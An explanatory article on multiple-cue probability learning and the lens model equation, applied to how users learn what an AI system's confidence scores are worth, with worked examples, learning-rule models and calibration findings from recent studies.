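# Multiple-cue probability learning as a model of how people learn what AI confidence is worth

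## Cue-learning experiments and AI confidence scores

Multiple-cue probability learning is the process by which people learn, over repeated trials, to predict an outcome from several imperfect signals. Psychologists use the same name for the laboratory experiments they use to study it. A doctor reading a patient's symptoms faces this kind of problem, as does a forecaster looking at today's temperature and rainfall. No single signal is enough, so they have to learn from experience how much each one is worth. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications.

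A person using an AI system that shows a confidence score with each answer has a similar learning problem. Answers marked "90%" may be right nine times in ten, three times in four, or no more often than answers marked "60%". Unless someone has measured how accurate the answers are at each score and told the user, the user has to learn this by seeing how the answers turn out.

### What happens in a trial

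Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate the task with a tourist in Manhattan. A guide repeatedly asks the tourist to estimate the height of the next skyscraper, then gives the true height. The tourist can count floors or compare the building with its neighbors. Each piece of information available before the judgment is a cue, and the true height the tourist is trying to predict is the criterion.

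Laboratory versions replace the skyscrapers with something nobody has met before. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) reports an experiment with 972 students at Indiana University. On each trial, a display screen showed a square or a triangle built from either vertical or horizontal bars, and the student had three seconds to predict whether an arrow would point left or right. The true arrow then appeared for two seconds, with the figure and the student's answer still in view. The next figure followed after a blank of about a fifth of a second. Each student completed 300 trials. The students knew from their instructions that the figures might help, that being right every time was "virtually impossible", and that their predictions would not affect the arrows.

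A cue's validity is how strongly it is related to the criterion, which researchers usually give as a correlation or a hit rate. In one of Castellan's two tasks the validities were about 0 and 0.6, and in the other they were about 0.4 and 0.6. If both values of a cue come up equally often, and both arrows do too, a correlation of 0.6 means that the cue points to the right answer in 80 cases out of 100, and a correlation of 0 means that it does so in 50, the same as guessing.

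The matching quantity on the person's side is the cue weight, which measures how strongly their judgments depend on the cue. Experimenters calculate the weights from the judgments because people are poor at reporting their own. Judges overestimate their use of minor cues and underestimate their use of major ones, according to the studies that Rose (1974) reviewed in *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*. With two-valued cues, Castellan correlated each cue with the student's responses, so the weight for the bars is 1 for a student who always follows them and 0 for one who ignores them. With numerical cues, the usual tool is regression, which finds the set of weights that best reproduces the person's judgments. *A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes* has a recent example, with a separate regression for each participant in each of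 five blocks of trials and the resulting weights plotted next to the best possible ones. The experiments run to a hundred trials or several hundred partly because people need time to learn and the experimenter needs enough judgments per block to measure how the weights change.

In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, as summarized by Holzworth, 57 people made 200 predictions from three cues. The best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their weights were mildly flattened, meaning too low for the good cue and too high for the poor one. Their achievement, the correlation between their judgments and the criterion, was about 0.73, while the best strategy would have reached 0.83.

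Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, divide versions of the task by whether the cues take discrete values, such as red or green, or vary continuously, like the length of a bar. Todd and Hammond's 1965 cards used continuous cues. Each card showed a circle with a chord and a pointer, and participants used the circle's size and the positions of the chord and pointer to estimate the number on the back. The weather prediction task is a popular discrete version. In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, the cues are four cartoon sea animals. One to three of them appear on each trial, and the participant chooses between sun and snow.

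Outcome feedback means showing the learner the true outcome after each judgment, with an arrow on the screen or a number on the back of a card. The learner then has to work out each cue's validity from single cases. Task information means telling people directly how the cues relate to the criterion. Some of Castellan's students got it every 10 or 20 trials, as a number for each cue from 0 (useless) to 1 (correct prediction every time). For someone using an AI system, outcome feedback is finding out whether a particular answer was right. Task information would be a line such as "answers marked 90% have been right 75% of the time".

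### Where the method came from

The experiments grew out of research on perception. Egon Brunswik held that people cannot perceive an object's size or distance directly and must infer it from fallible cues, which work like a lens between the person and the world. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, notes that the lens image came from his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik added the experiments and the statistics.

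In 1951 Brunswik and Herma gave people objects to hold and put the heavier ones in one hand more often than in the other, at odds of 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. The participants developed an illusion about weight that depended on the hand. The illusion grew quickly, then slowly receded to an intermediate level, and it went against what they were learning consciously. Smedslund's 1955 monograph reported the first experiments with multiple cues, in which people learned slowly. In the same year Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots, and the median correlation with the patients' actual test scores was 0.47. Hammond and his students in the United States, and Mats Björkman and his student Berndt Brehmer in Sweden, ran the large research programs that followed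 in the 1960s and 1970s.

### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence score is the number an AI displays as its probability of being right about a given case. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that many classification systems compute such a number while producing their answer. A chatbot may just write one when a user asks for it.

Two properties decide what the score is worth. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. Suppose that three systems each answer 200 questions, and that each attaches 90% to half of its answers and 60% to the other half:

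| System | Right answers at 90% | Right answers at 60% | Validity of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.35 |
| B | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.31 |
| C | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0 |

System A is calibrated. System B is overconfident by 15 points at both levels, but its score still separates better answers from worse ones almost as well as A's. System C's score is worthless, but its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the problem.

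The last column treats the score as a cue and the correctness of the answer as the criterion. Validity in this sense measures discrimination, not calibration, so the correlation would stay the same if every 90% that system B displays became 99%. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give an extreme example of an imaginary participant who assigns 100% to every correct response and 99% to every wrong one, and so discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. Poor calibration leads users to misread the score, which experience might correct. Experience can't help if the score doesn't discriminate at all, because the score then carries no information about which answers are correct.

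Both faults appear in recent models. In the "clean" condition of a question-answering audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5, but about 102 of them (83%) were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers in that range, with an average confidence of 94.5, and about 92 (95%) were right. Almost all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers also fell in this range, so its confidence score can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

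The gap between stated confidence and actual success can be much wider on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its mean stated probability of success was 0.617, and its observed success rate was 0.103. Some of that gap may come from the selection, since choosing problems with high confidence ratings tends to pick out those on which the model is overconfident, but a mathematician who relied on the ratings for these problems would still encounter it.

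Evidence is mixed on whether AI confidence scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the task in its title and found that, for five of them, stated confidence either did not predict correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The score mostly indicated which model had produced it. By contrast, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy over several sets of questions. No fixed discount would correct those scores, however, because the models were overconfident on the hardest items of one test and underconfident on the easiest, where they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time.

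A user also can't rely on a model's general reputation to judge its confidence scores. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A user who has learned how often one model is right when it reports 90% confidence may have to relearn this for its successor.

### Two forms of the AI task

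A researcher can turn this into a cue-learning experiment in two ways. In the simpler one, the user predicts whether the AI is right, and the AI's confidence score is the only cue. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran this version online with 200 participants. Colored dots moved on the screen for one second, and the AI named the most frequent color and gave a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant then judged the AI "Correct" or "Wrong" and immediately found out whether that judgment was right. All the colors were in fact equally frequent, so looking harder at the dots could not help. The AI was right on half of the 50 trials, so a participant who always or never trusted it could expect to judge 50% of them correctly. Doing better required learning what the confidence score meant.

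Participants learn both a baseline trust and a confidence sensitivity. Baseline trust is the part of their belief in the AI's answer that doesn't depend on the displayed score, and confidence sensitivity is how much that belief changes when the score changes. A user who has been taking the scores from system B in the table at face value mainly needs less baseline trust, while the right confidence sensitivity for system C is zero.

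The score in this experiment was an unusually good cue. An ideal observer could have used it to judge the AI correctly on 97% of trials. With system A, by contrast, the user should accept every answer, whether the score is 60% or 90%, and would be right 75% of the time with or without the score. A score like A's becomes useful when the user has other information to weigh against it.

In the second form of the task, the user predicts the state of the world, and the AI's answer, with its confidence score, is one cue alongside the user's own evidence. Li and Steyvers used this form in *Beyond Accuracy*. On each of 100 trials, their 110 participants watched a three-second animation with 150 dots of one color and 100 of each of three others. They named the most frequent color and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise both of their own. At the end of each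 trial they learned the true color. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own. The AI was right 66% of the time in four of the five groups and 55% in the fifth.

The second form is closer to most real work, and it is harder to learn. Suppose a user is right eight times in ten when they feel fairly sure of an answer, and system B gives a different answer at 90%. The user should keep their own answer, because a 90% score from system B is really worth only 75%, though at face value it would favor the AI. To choose correctly, the user has to learn the worth of both the AI's score and their own feeling of sureness from the same feedback. Having their own evidence might even slow down learning about the score, an effect that psychologists call cue competition. Unlike the arrows and bars, a score of 90 also carries no information about the color of the dots until the user knows which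 color the AI picked. A relation like this, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the value of another, is called configural.

### How a score differs from an abstract cue

Castellan's students had no reason to connect a triangle with a left arrow. A confidence score, by contrast, is presented as a probability, and people already have an idea of what it means (the word "confidence" alone may give them one). They have little left to learn if that probability is accurate, but otherwise they have to replace an existing belief instead of forming a new one.

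Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, illustrate the required correction for human advisors with two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on their last math test. Anna is 90% confident of solving a new equation and Emma is 70% confident, so Anna seems the better person to ask. But after the test, Anna had been sure she had a perfect score, while Emma had guessed 60%. Adjusting for Anna's overconfidence and Emma's underconfidence puts Anna's chances at around 60% and Emma's at around 80%. Stanciu and Fiser call the original figures stated confidence and the adjusted ones recalibrated confidence. An abstract cue, such as the length of a bar, has no such pair of values because it is not a forecast.

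The score also seems to come from an advisor. Without other evidence, people tend to assume that a more confident advisor is more accurate, which Stanciu and Fiser, following earlier work, call the confidence heuristic. People also hold confident errors against an advisor, as they would not against an abstract cue such as a triangle. In a 2007 courtroom vignette by Tenney and colleagues, readers found a confident eyewitness more credible than a hesitant one as long as they knew of no mistake, and less credible once the witness turned out to be wrong. Whether people treat an AI's score like a colleague's assurance or like a reading on a dial is an empirical question, and the answer affects which older experiments are the right comparison.

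Cue-learning experiments nearly always show people the true outcome immediately after every trial. At work, as Rose observed half a century ago, this feedback is often delayed, intermittent or missing.

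## The lens model equation applied to a confidence score

A user's judgments may turn out badly because the user gives the AI's score the wrong weight, applies the right weights inconsistently, or has cues too poor for anyone to do well. The lens model equation, which Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, separates these possibilities by splitting achievement into parts.

### Two regressions on the same cues

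Suppose that an inspector in a workshop estimates how worn some used bearings are. The inspector has two cues: an AI's confidence that the bearing is worn past its limit, and how rough the bearing feels in the hand. After a hundred bearings, a researcher has the cue values, the inspector's estimates and the true wear, which instruments measured later. The researcher fits two linear regressions with the same cues, one for the criterion and one for the judgments:

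measured wear = b₁ × AI score + b₂ × roughness + error

inspector's estimate = w₁ × AI score + w₂ × roughness + error

The b's are the best weights for the task, and the w's are the inspector's own cue weights. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two regressions:

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Re, called predictability, is the correlation between the first regression's predictions and the criterion. It is a property of the task, and no weighted sum of these cues can correlate more strongly with the criterion.

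Rs, or consistency, is the same figure for the second regression and measures how well a single set of weights reproduces the inspector's estimates. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, people who see identical cues twice often judge them differently. This inconsistency keeps Rs below 1.

G, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It compares the best weights with the inspector's, as if the inspector applied their own weights without error. When the cues are uncorrelated and standardized (rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), G is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, so only the proportions between the weights matter. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses a cosine of this kind to compare the cue weights behind language models' decisions with those behind the past decisions of a court and a lender.

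C, the residual term, is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if the inspector uses useful information that the researcher left out, such as a smell of burnt oil, or uses a cue correctly but nonlinearly. It contributes more when both regressions leave a lot unexplained.

The researcher has to code every confidence score as the probability of the same outcome. If an AI answers "worn" at 90% for one bearing and "sound" at 90% for the next, the two scores should be entered as a 90% and a 10% chance of wear. If both were entered as 90%, the scores would predict little or nothing, and an inspector's sensible use of them would show up in C.

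### A worked example

Let the AI score have a validity of 0.6 and the inspector's own evidence a validity of 0.4. Both cues are standardized, they are uncorrelated, and C is zero. The best weights are then the validities themselves, and Re = √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72. Let Rs be 0.8, which is also the average over the 259 task environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected. An inspector who weights the two cues equally gets

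G = (0.6 + 0.4) / (0.721 × √2) = 0.981

achievement = 0.981 × 0.721 × 0.8 = 0.566

The table compares this inspector with equally consistent inspectors who have different weights. Correlations are hard to picture, so the last column shows how often each inspector would correctly pick the more worn of two bearings. It uses a conversion from *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006), which for normally distributed quantities is ½ + arcsin(achievement)/π.

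| Inspector's weights | G | Achievement | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights: 0.6 for the AI, 0.4 for own evidence | 1.00 | 0.58 | 70% |
| Equal weights | 0.98 | 0.57 | 69% |
| Swapped weights: 0.4 for the AI, 0.6 for own evidence | 0.92 | 0.53 | 68% |
| Best weights, plus 0.4 for a useless third cue | 0.87 | 0.50 | 67% |
| AI score only | 0.83 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Own evidence only | 0.55 | 0.32 | 60% |
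| Best weights, but with the AI score's sign reversed | −0.38 | −0.22 | 43% |

Weighting the cues equally barely reduces achievement, and an inspector who ranks the cues backwards loses only two percentage points. Ignoring the AI reduces achievement by nearly half, and reading its score the wrong way round is worse than tossing a coin.

Inconsistency also lowers achievement. If the inspector with equal weights became perfectly consistent, achievement would rise from 0.57 to 0.71, while switching to the best weights at the old level of consistency would raise it only to 0.58. This inspector would do better to copy the AI's score, since a perfectly consistent copy achieves 0.60. Hogarth and Karelaia show that combining cues beats the best single cue only when G × Rs is greater than that cue's validity divided by Re. Here the threshold is 0.83, and the inspector's G × Rs is 0.78.

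The same arithmetic can estimate how much the mildly flattened weights mattered in the 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers. If the three cues were uncorrelated, G was about 0.99. Flattening would then explain only a small part of the 0.10 gap between the participants' achievement and the best strategy's. Inconsistency would explain most of the rest.

### Why flat weights can be nearly optimal

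Researchers on statistical prediction reached the same conclusion from real data in the 1970s. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "improper" if its weights are not optimally fitted, such as when they are equal, guessed or random.

Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 random models for each of five data sets. They chose the sign of each weight by judgment and drew its size at random. In one data set, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten variables. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the grades on average. Linear models of the students' own predictions did better, at 0.50, because a model applies the same weights every time. The random models reached 0.51, so the students' weights predicted no better than random weights with the right signs. Equal weights reached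 0.60, and optimal weights reached 0.69.

The remaining gap of 0.09 is not trivial, but part of it is an artifact, because the optimal weights were fitted to the same grades they were predicting. When the researchers estimated regression weights on some of the data and tested them on the rest, the correlation was 0.57, slightly below the correlation for equal weights. Dawes estimates that regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per cue to beat equal weights. A user with two cues would therefore need 30 or 40 cases with known outcomes, assuming, generously, that the user learns as efficiently as a regression.

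The reason is that changing the weights near their best values hardly changes the predictions, which Dawes, following von Winterfeldt and Edwards, calls a "flat maximum." If X and Y are uncorrelated and standardized, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80, although each gives double weight to a different cue.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, works out the expected loss from replacing every weight with 0.5 when there are k uncorrelated, standardized cues whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. The expected squared error in each weight is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48 of the criterion's variance, about 4% for two cues. (Wainer printed k/96 because he left the density of the uniform distribution out of the integral.) The loss is smaller in the bearing example because the weights, 0.6 and 0.4, are close to 0.5. Equal weights explain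 50% of the variance in wear, compared with 52% for the best weights.

This makes a high G weaker evidence of learning than it looks. An inspector who knows only that both cues point toward wear, and not which is better, has a G of 0.98. *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (Castellan, 1973) and a later paper by Castellan question how far G can be interpreted, given the mathematical constraints on it. Karelaia and Hogarth saw little sign of the problem in their summary data, perhaps because so many of the experiments used uncorrelated cues.

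### When flat weights cost more

The result depends on conditions that a confidence score may not meet. The first is that people give every cue a weight with the right sign. They usually do this for a score labeled "confidence", but some AI systems have given higher scores when wrong than when right, and a user who gives such a score a positive weight has the sign wrong.

Wainer also tells analysts to drop cues with very small weights before adding up the rest, but someone who can't tell that a cue is worthless won't drop it. Suppose the AI in the workshop has a worthless score, like system C's, and the inspector's own evidence still has a validity of 0.4. Equal weights now give a G of 0.71 and an achievement of 0.23, compared with 0.32 if the inspector ignored the AI. Flattening therefore reduces achievement much more when the AI's score is uninformative than when it is informative.

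Very unequal validities cause a milder version of this problem. Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how well several simple strategies perform in hypothetical three-cue environments. Equal weights did best when the three validities were equal. When each cue had half the validity of the one before, strategies that relied on the best cue did better, and if the cues were also strongly correlated, using only one cue worked best.

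Exact weights matter even less when the cues are positively correlated. X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.93 if X and Y correlate 0.5, but only 0.50 if X and Y correlate −0.5. Dawes therefore limits the result to cues without negative correlations. A workshop could accidentally create a negative correlation by sending the inspector only the bearings on which the AI's score and a first inspection disagreed.

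Researchers also disagree about how often equal weights are good enough in practice. Dana and Dawes concluded from simulations in 2004 that social scientists should nearly always weight predictors equally or by their correlations with the criterion. *Simpler Isn't Better* partly replicated those simulations with parameters restricted to a range plausible for social science, and the results could look quite different. It recommends ordinary regression unless the analyst already knows a lot about how the parameters are related, which is rare. This disagreement is about which weights an analyst should choose and doesn't affect the arithmetic of the bearing example, but it is a good reason not to assume that equal weights are always fine.

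### What the equation cannot show

A regression can reproduce someone's judgments without describing how they made them. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic" in 1960, meaning that a weighted sum can simulate the judge's thinking whether or not the judge computes one. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, participants learned from outcome feedback to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness. The true value was the sum of the products of each pair of cues (size × eccentricity, and so on), so no cue had a separate effect. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three cues correlated 0.97 with the true value. If a weighted sum fitted an inspector's estimates equally well, a researcher could not conclude that the inspector was adding. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when cues do not combine by addition, it may be impossible to assess the importance of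 a single cue.

The equation also assumes that each person uses one fixed set of weights, which is a problem in a study of learning because weights change as people learn. An inspector might ignore the AI for 50 bearings, then discover that it is useful and apply the best weights to the next 50, with perfect consistency within each half. A single regression over all 100 bearings gives a G of 0.88 and an Rs of 0.88. Someone who saw only these values would conclude that the inspector was slightly erratic and used fairly good weights, which is not an accurate description of either half of the session.

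Splitting the trials into blocks helps, but rolling regression is a finer method. It re-estimates the weights over a moving window of recent trials. Lagnado and colleagues used it in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), where participants learned a task with four cues. Earlier researchers had concluded that people used various suboptimal strategies in such tasks. The rolling analysis suggested that these apparent strategies were a by-product of people updating gradually as they learned how the cues related to the outcomes. Weights can also change because the task has changed. In the three experiments of *Learning in a changing environment*, participants responded to both abrupt and gradual changes in what the cues were worth, much as a user might have to when a new model replaces the old one.

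Finally, correlations do not register every kind of error. If an inspector overestimates the wear of every bearing by the same amount, their achievement is unchanged. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the correlational approach in effect penalizes errors by their square and treats overestimates and underestimates equally. That may be wrong for real work, where missing a worn bearing can cost far more than replacing a sound one.

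### When the outcome is right or wrong

When the confidence score is the only cue, as in the simpler form of the AI task, both regressions produce straight-line functions of that score, so matching (G) is 1 if the user has the sign of the slope right and −1 if not. Baseline trust doesn't affect achievement, because adding a constant to the user's beliefs leaves every correlation unchanged. A user who takes system B's inflated scores at face value therefore has the same achievement as one who has learned to subtract 15 points.

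The problem is worse when users can answer only "Correct" or "Wrong". A user who has learned that system A's answers are always worth accepting will say "Correct" every time. Because those judgments never vary, their correlation with the outcome is undefined. In that case, the share of judgments that are right is a more useful measure.

A straight line is also a poor model of a yes-or-no outcome, since it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by making the logarithm of the odds a linear function of the cues. When it is fitted to a user's judgments of whether the AI is right, the intercept reflects baseline trust and the slope reflects confidence sensitivity. Researchers studying confidence scores need to estimate both.

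The choice of method can change the conclusions about individuals. Hamm and Yang (2017), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, analyzed one set of yes-or-no judgments about patients in four ways. For up to a quarter of the participants, the cue identified as most important depended on the method. The logistic version explained the largest share of achievement, but it was more sensitive to correlations between the cues when there were few cases. Using participants' confidence ratings to turn their yes-or-no answers into a graded scale raised measured achievement slightly but required more work from them. A study of AI scores could do the equivalent by asking users how likely the AI is to be right, from 0 to 100%, which would also let the user of system A show what they have learned.

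## Learning rules and how much feedback they need

A logistic regression can estimate a user's baseline trust and confidence sensitivity over a run of trials, but it doesn't show how feedback produced them. Psychologists have proposed that people may slightly adjust the weight they give each cue after every error, test hypotheses about what a cue means, or learn which cues deserve attention. These mechanisms can operate together, but they imply different changes in a user's behavior after the user sees a confident AI get something wrong.

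### Correcting errors

Under the delta rule, a belief changes by the prediction error, which is the outcome minus what the person expected, multiplied by a learning rate. The best-known version is Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model of animal conditioning. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) applies this model to people who saw a "like" or "dislike" cue, heard some music and rated it from 1 to 9. The expected rating for each cue started at 5. With a learning rate of 0.3, a listener who saw "like" and then rated the music 8 would raise the expectation for "like" to 5 + 0.3 × (8 − 5) = 5.9.

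When several cues appear together, the model adds up their predictions and uses the error in the total to adjust every cue's weight. A new cue therefore gains little weight if the old ones already predict the outcome.

Li and Steyvers adapt the rule to confidence scores using log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Their model is

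believed log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the displayed score

where b is baseline trust and w is confidence sensitivity. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value, which is right for the calibrated system A from the first section. System B, whose scores were 15 points too high, calls for b = −0.49 and w = 0.73. The uninformative system C calls for b = 1.10 and w = 0. (A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so anyone fitting the model has to cap it at, say, 99%.)

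After each trial the user learns whether the AI was right, which counts as 1, or wrong, which counts as 0. The updates are

prediction error = outcome − believed probability

new b = b + learning rate × prediction error

new w = w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of the displayed score

Li and Steyvers allow different learning rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers. The example below uses 0.2 throughout. It starts from b = 0.6 and w = 0.69, the averages they inferred for their participants before any feedback. The AI displays 90% and is wrong:

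- belief before feedback: 0.6 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12 in log-odds, or 89%
- prediction error: 0 − 0.89 = −0.89
- new b: 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.42
- new w: 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.30
- belief at 90% after feedback: 0.42 + 0.30 × 2.20 = 1.08 in log-odds, or 75%

The user has seen no new evidence about any other score, but beliefs about those change too:

| Displayed score | Belief before the error | Belief after the error |
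|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 75% |
| 60% | 71% | 63% |
| 30% | 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 29% | 44% |

This happens because the model uses a single line in log-odds, defined by b and w, rather than a separate belief for each score, so changing b and w moves the whole line. The fall in b lowers belief everywhere. The fall in w makes the line flatter, which lowers belief for scores above 50% and raises it for scores below 50%. The two effects cancel at a score of about 39%, and below that the user trusts the AI more than before. That is an odd response to a mistake, but it makes some sense, because if high scores are less reliable than they seemed, low scores may also be weaker evidence that the AI is wrong.

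The error also changed the user's belief much more than a success would have, because the user already expected success. Had the AI been right, belief at 90% would have risen only from 89% to 90%. After the error, it would take five right answers in a row at 90% to bring belief back to 89%. A user can therefore lose trust quickly and regain it slowly without weighting failures more heavily than successes.

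With a constant learning rate, beliefs never settle. Suppose answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time, and the user has learned this. An error on the next answer marked 90% would still cut the user's estimate to 56%, and a success would raise it to 80%. A smaller learning rate would reduce these swings but slow the initial learning.

### Testing hypotheses

Berndt Brehmer argued in the 1970s that people learn how a cue relates to a criterion by testing hypotheses. A user might start with the rule "the higher the score, the better the answer", keep it while it seems to work, and replace it when it fails. People try some kinds of rule before others, so they may take a long time to find a relation they rarely think of.

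A confidence score is hard to test in this way because no single trial can refute it. Even when the score is calibrated, answers given at 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten. Klayman points out that without logically decisive tests, there is no logically required way to revise a hypothesis, so people have to accumulate and interpret evidence. Users who revise too quickly will drop a correct rule after ordinary bad luck, but waiting for more evidence means keeping a wrong rule for longer.

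On this account, belief should stay flat for a while and then jump. It may also follow different rules for different ranges of the score. Holzworth summarizes a 1966 study in which Azuma and Cronbach concluded that learners split a problem into parts and found a rule for each, perhaps merging the rules later. An AI user might learn "trust 100% and ignore everything else", and a single b and w would describe that rule badly.

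*Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, by Edgell, Neace and colleagues, describes and extends a formal hypothesis model that Castellan and Edgell proposed in 1973. In the model, the person considers on each trial whether each item of information would lead to a correct answer. The items are the single cues, the patterns they form, and the base rate (how often each outcome occurs overall). The person keeps generating hypotheses until exactly one item looks useful, then uses that item to choose a response by the same process. Someone who followed the AI's score on 60% of trials and their own evidence on the other 40% would never combine the two on a single trial, but a regression over all the trials would give each an intermediate weight.

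The model can't predict how many trials a user needs, because Castellan and Edgell specified where the probabilities should end up after learning but not how feedback changes them. The extended version fits the final judgments of Edgell and colleagues' participants almost perfectly, but this is weak support because it uses six free parameters to fit eight response proportions in each condition.

### Shifting attention

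*A model of probabilistic category learning* (Kruschke and Johansen, 1999) gives attention the central role in its model, RASHNL ("Rapid Attention SHifts aNd Learning"). *Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) explains how RASHNL works. In the case of AI confidence, a user might see a 90% score next to a long explanation.

1. The new case activates memories of earlier cases according to how similar they are. Attention determines how much each cue counts in that comparison. If the user is attending mostly to the score, earlier cases with scores near 90% dominate, whatever their explanations looked like.
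2. The active memories predict an outcome through associations that the user has already learned.
3. Feedback reveals the error, and attention moves at once toward cues that reduce it and away from cues that increase it.
4. The user retains some of that shift for later trials and adjusts the associations between the active memories and the outcome.

RASHNL learns only from error, so it is related to the delta rule. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, had already tested a network that combined memory for individual cases with error-driven learning. RASHNL adds rapid shifts of limited attention.

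Because attention is limited, how much a user learns about the score should depend on what else is on the screen. A vivid but useless explanation could draw attention away from the score. A user who has learned to ignore one model's worthless score might also be slow to notice that the next model's score is informative. These are extrapolations from RASHNL, which Kruschke and Johansen built for cues with a few discrete values, not for percentages.

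There is good evidence that people carry learned attention over to new problems. In an experiment that Kruschke describes, people first sorted items with three two-valued features. Two of the features jointly determined the category, and the third was irrelevant. No single feature was correlated with the category, so people could not have learned useful weights on single features to carry over. The rule then changed without warning, and one feature alone determined the category. People learned the new rule much faster when that feature was one of the two they had been using. *Blocking and backward blocking involve learned inattention*, by Kruschke and Blair, reports a similar carry-over in a disease diagnosis task, where people were slow to learn about a symptom that an earlier cue had made redundant.

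The evidence on salience, a cue's power to attract attention, is more mixed. RASHNL gives each cue a single salience value that doesn't depend on its validity. Edgell and colleagues tested this with 118 students, who made 400 diagnoses from a figure's color, shape and size. Earlier work had found the three cues equally salient when only one was relevant. In this study two were relevant and equally valid, so RASHNL predicted that people would use them equally. On a scale where perfect use of a cue would be 0.5, color and shape received weights between 0.13 and 0.16, but size received only 0.06 to 0.08. A follow-up found that people had used shape partly because the circle resembled one of the response labels, "O". This resemblance can't explain why they also used size less than color when shape was irrelevant.

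RASHNL also correctly predicted that salience wouldn't matter when there was just one cue, because in the model salience works only through competition for attention. The students gave a conspicuous cue and an inconspicuous one almost identical weights (0.242 and 0.236) when each appeared alone.

RASHNL's learning rates also fall over time. Kruschke and Johansen (1998) argue in *An Attentionally-Based Connectionist Model of Overshadowing and Cue-Competition in Human Learning* that this suits tasks with frequent unavoidable errors. Falling rates would stop the belief in the earlier example from swinging between 56% and 80%. But they may also make a long-time user of one AI model slow to adapt to the next.

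### How much feedback an ideal learner needs

A falling learning rate is also what an ideal learner would use if the AI's accuracy is stable. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compare people with a Bayesian learner whose initial belief p₀ has the strength of S imaginary trials. After c right answers and f wrong ones, this learner's estimate of the AI's accuracy is

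(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

This is equivalent to a delta rule with a learning rate of one divided by the number of trials so far, including the imaginary trials and the current one. If S is 10 and the initial belief is 89%, a single error lowers the estimate to 81%, compared with 75% in the worked example. After 100 real trials, one more error would lower it by less than a percentage point.

Even an ideal learner can't extract more information than the trials contain. Suppose that a user wants to know whether "90%" really means 90% or only 75%. A standard formula, given in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's engineering handbook, estimates how many trials a statistical test would need:

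N = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.90 − 0.75)]²

= [(0.588 + 0.364) / 0.15]²

≈ 40

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the 90% figure is accurate. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the problem if the true figure is 75%. The formula treats counts of right answers as continuous, and NIST's recommended correction for this raises the number to 47.

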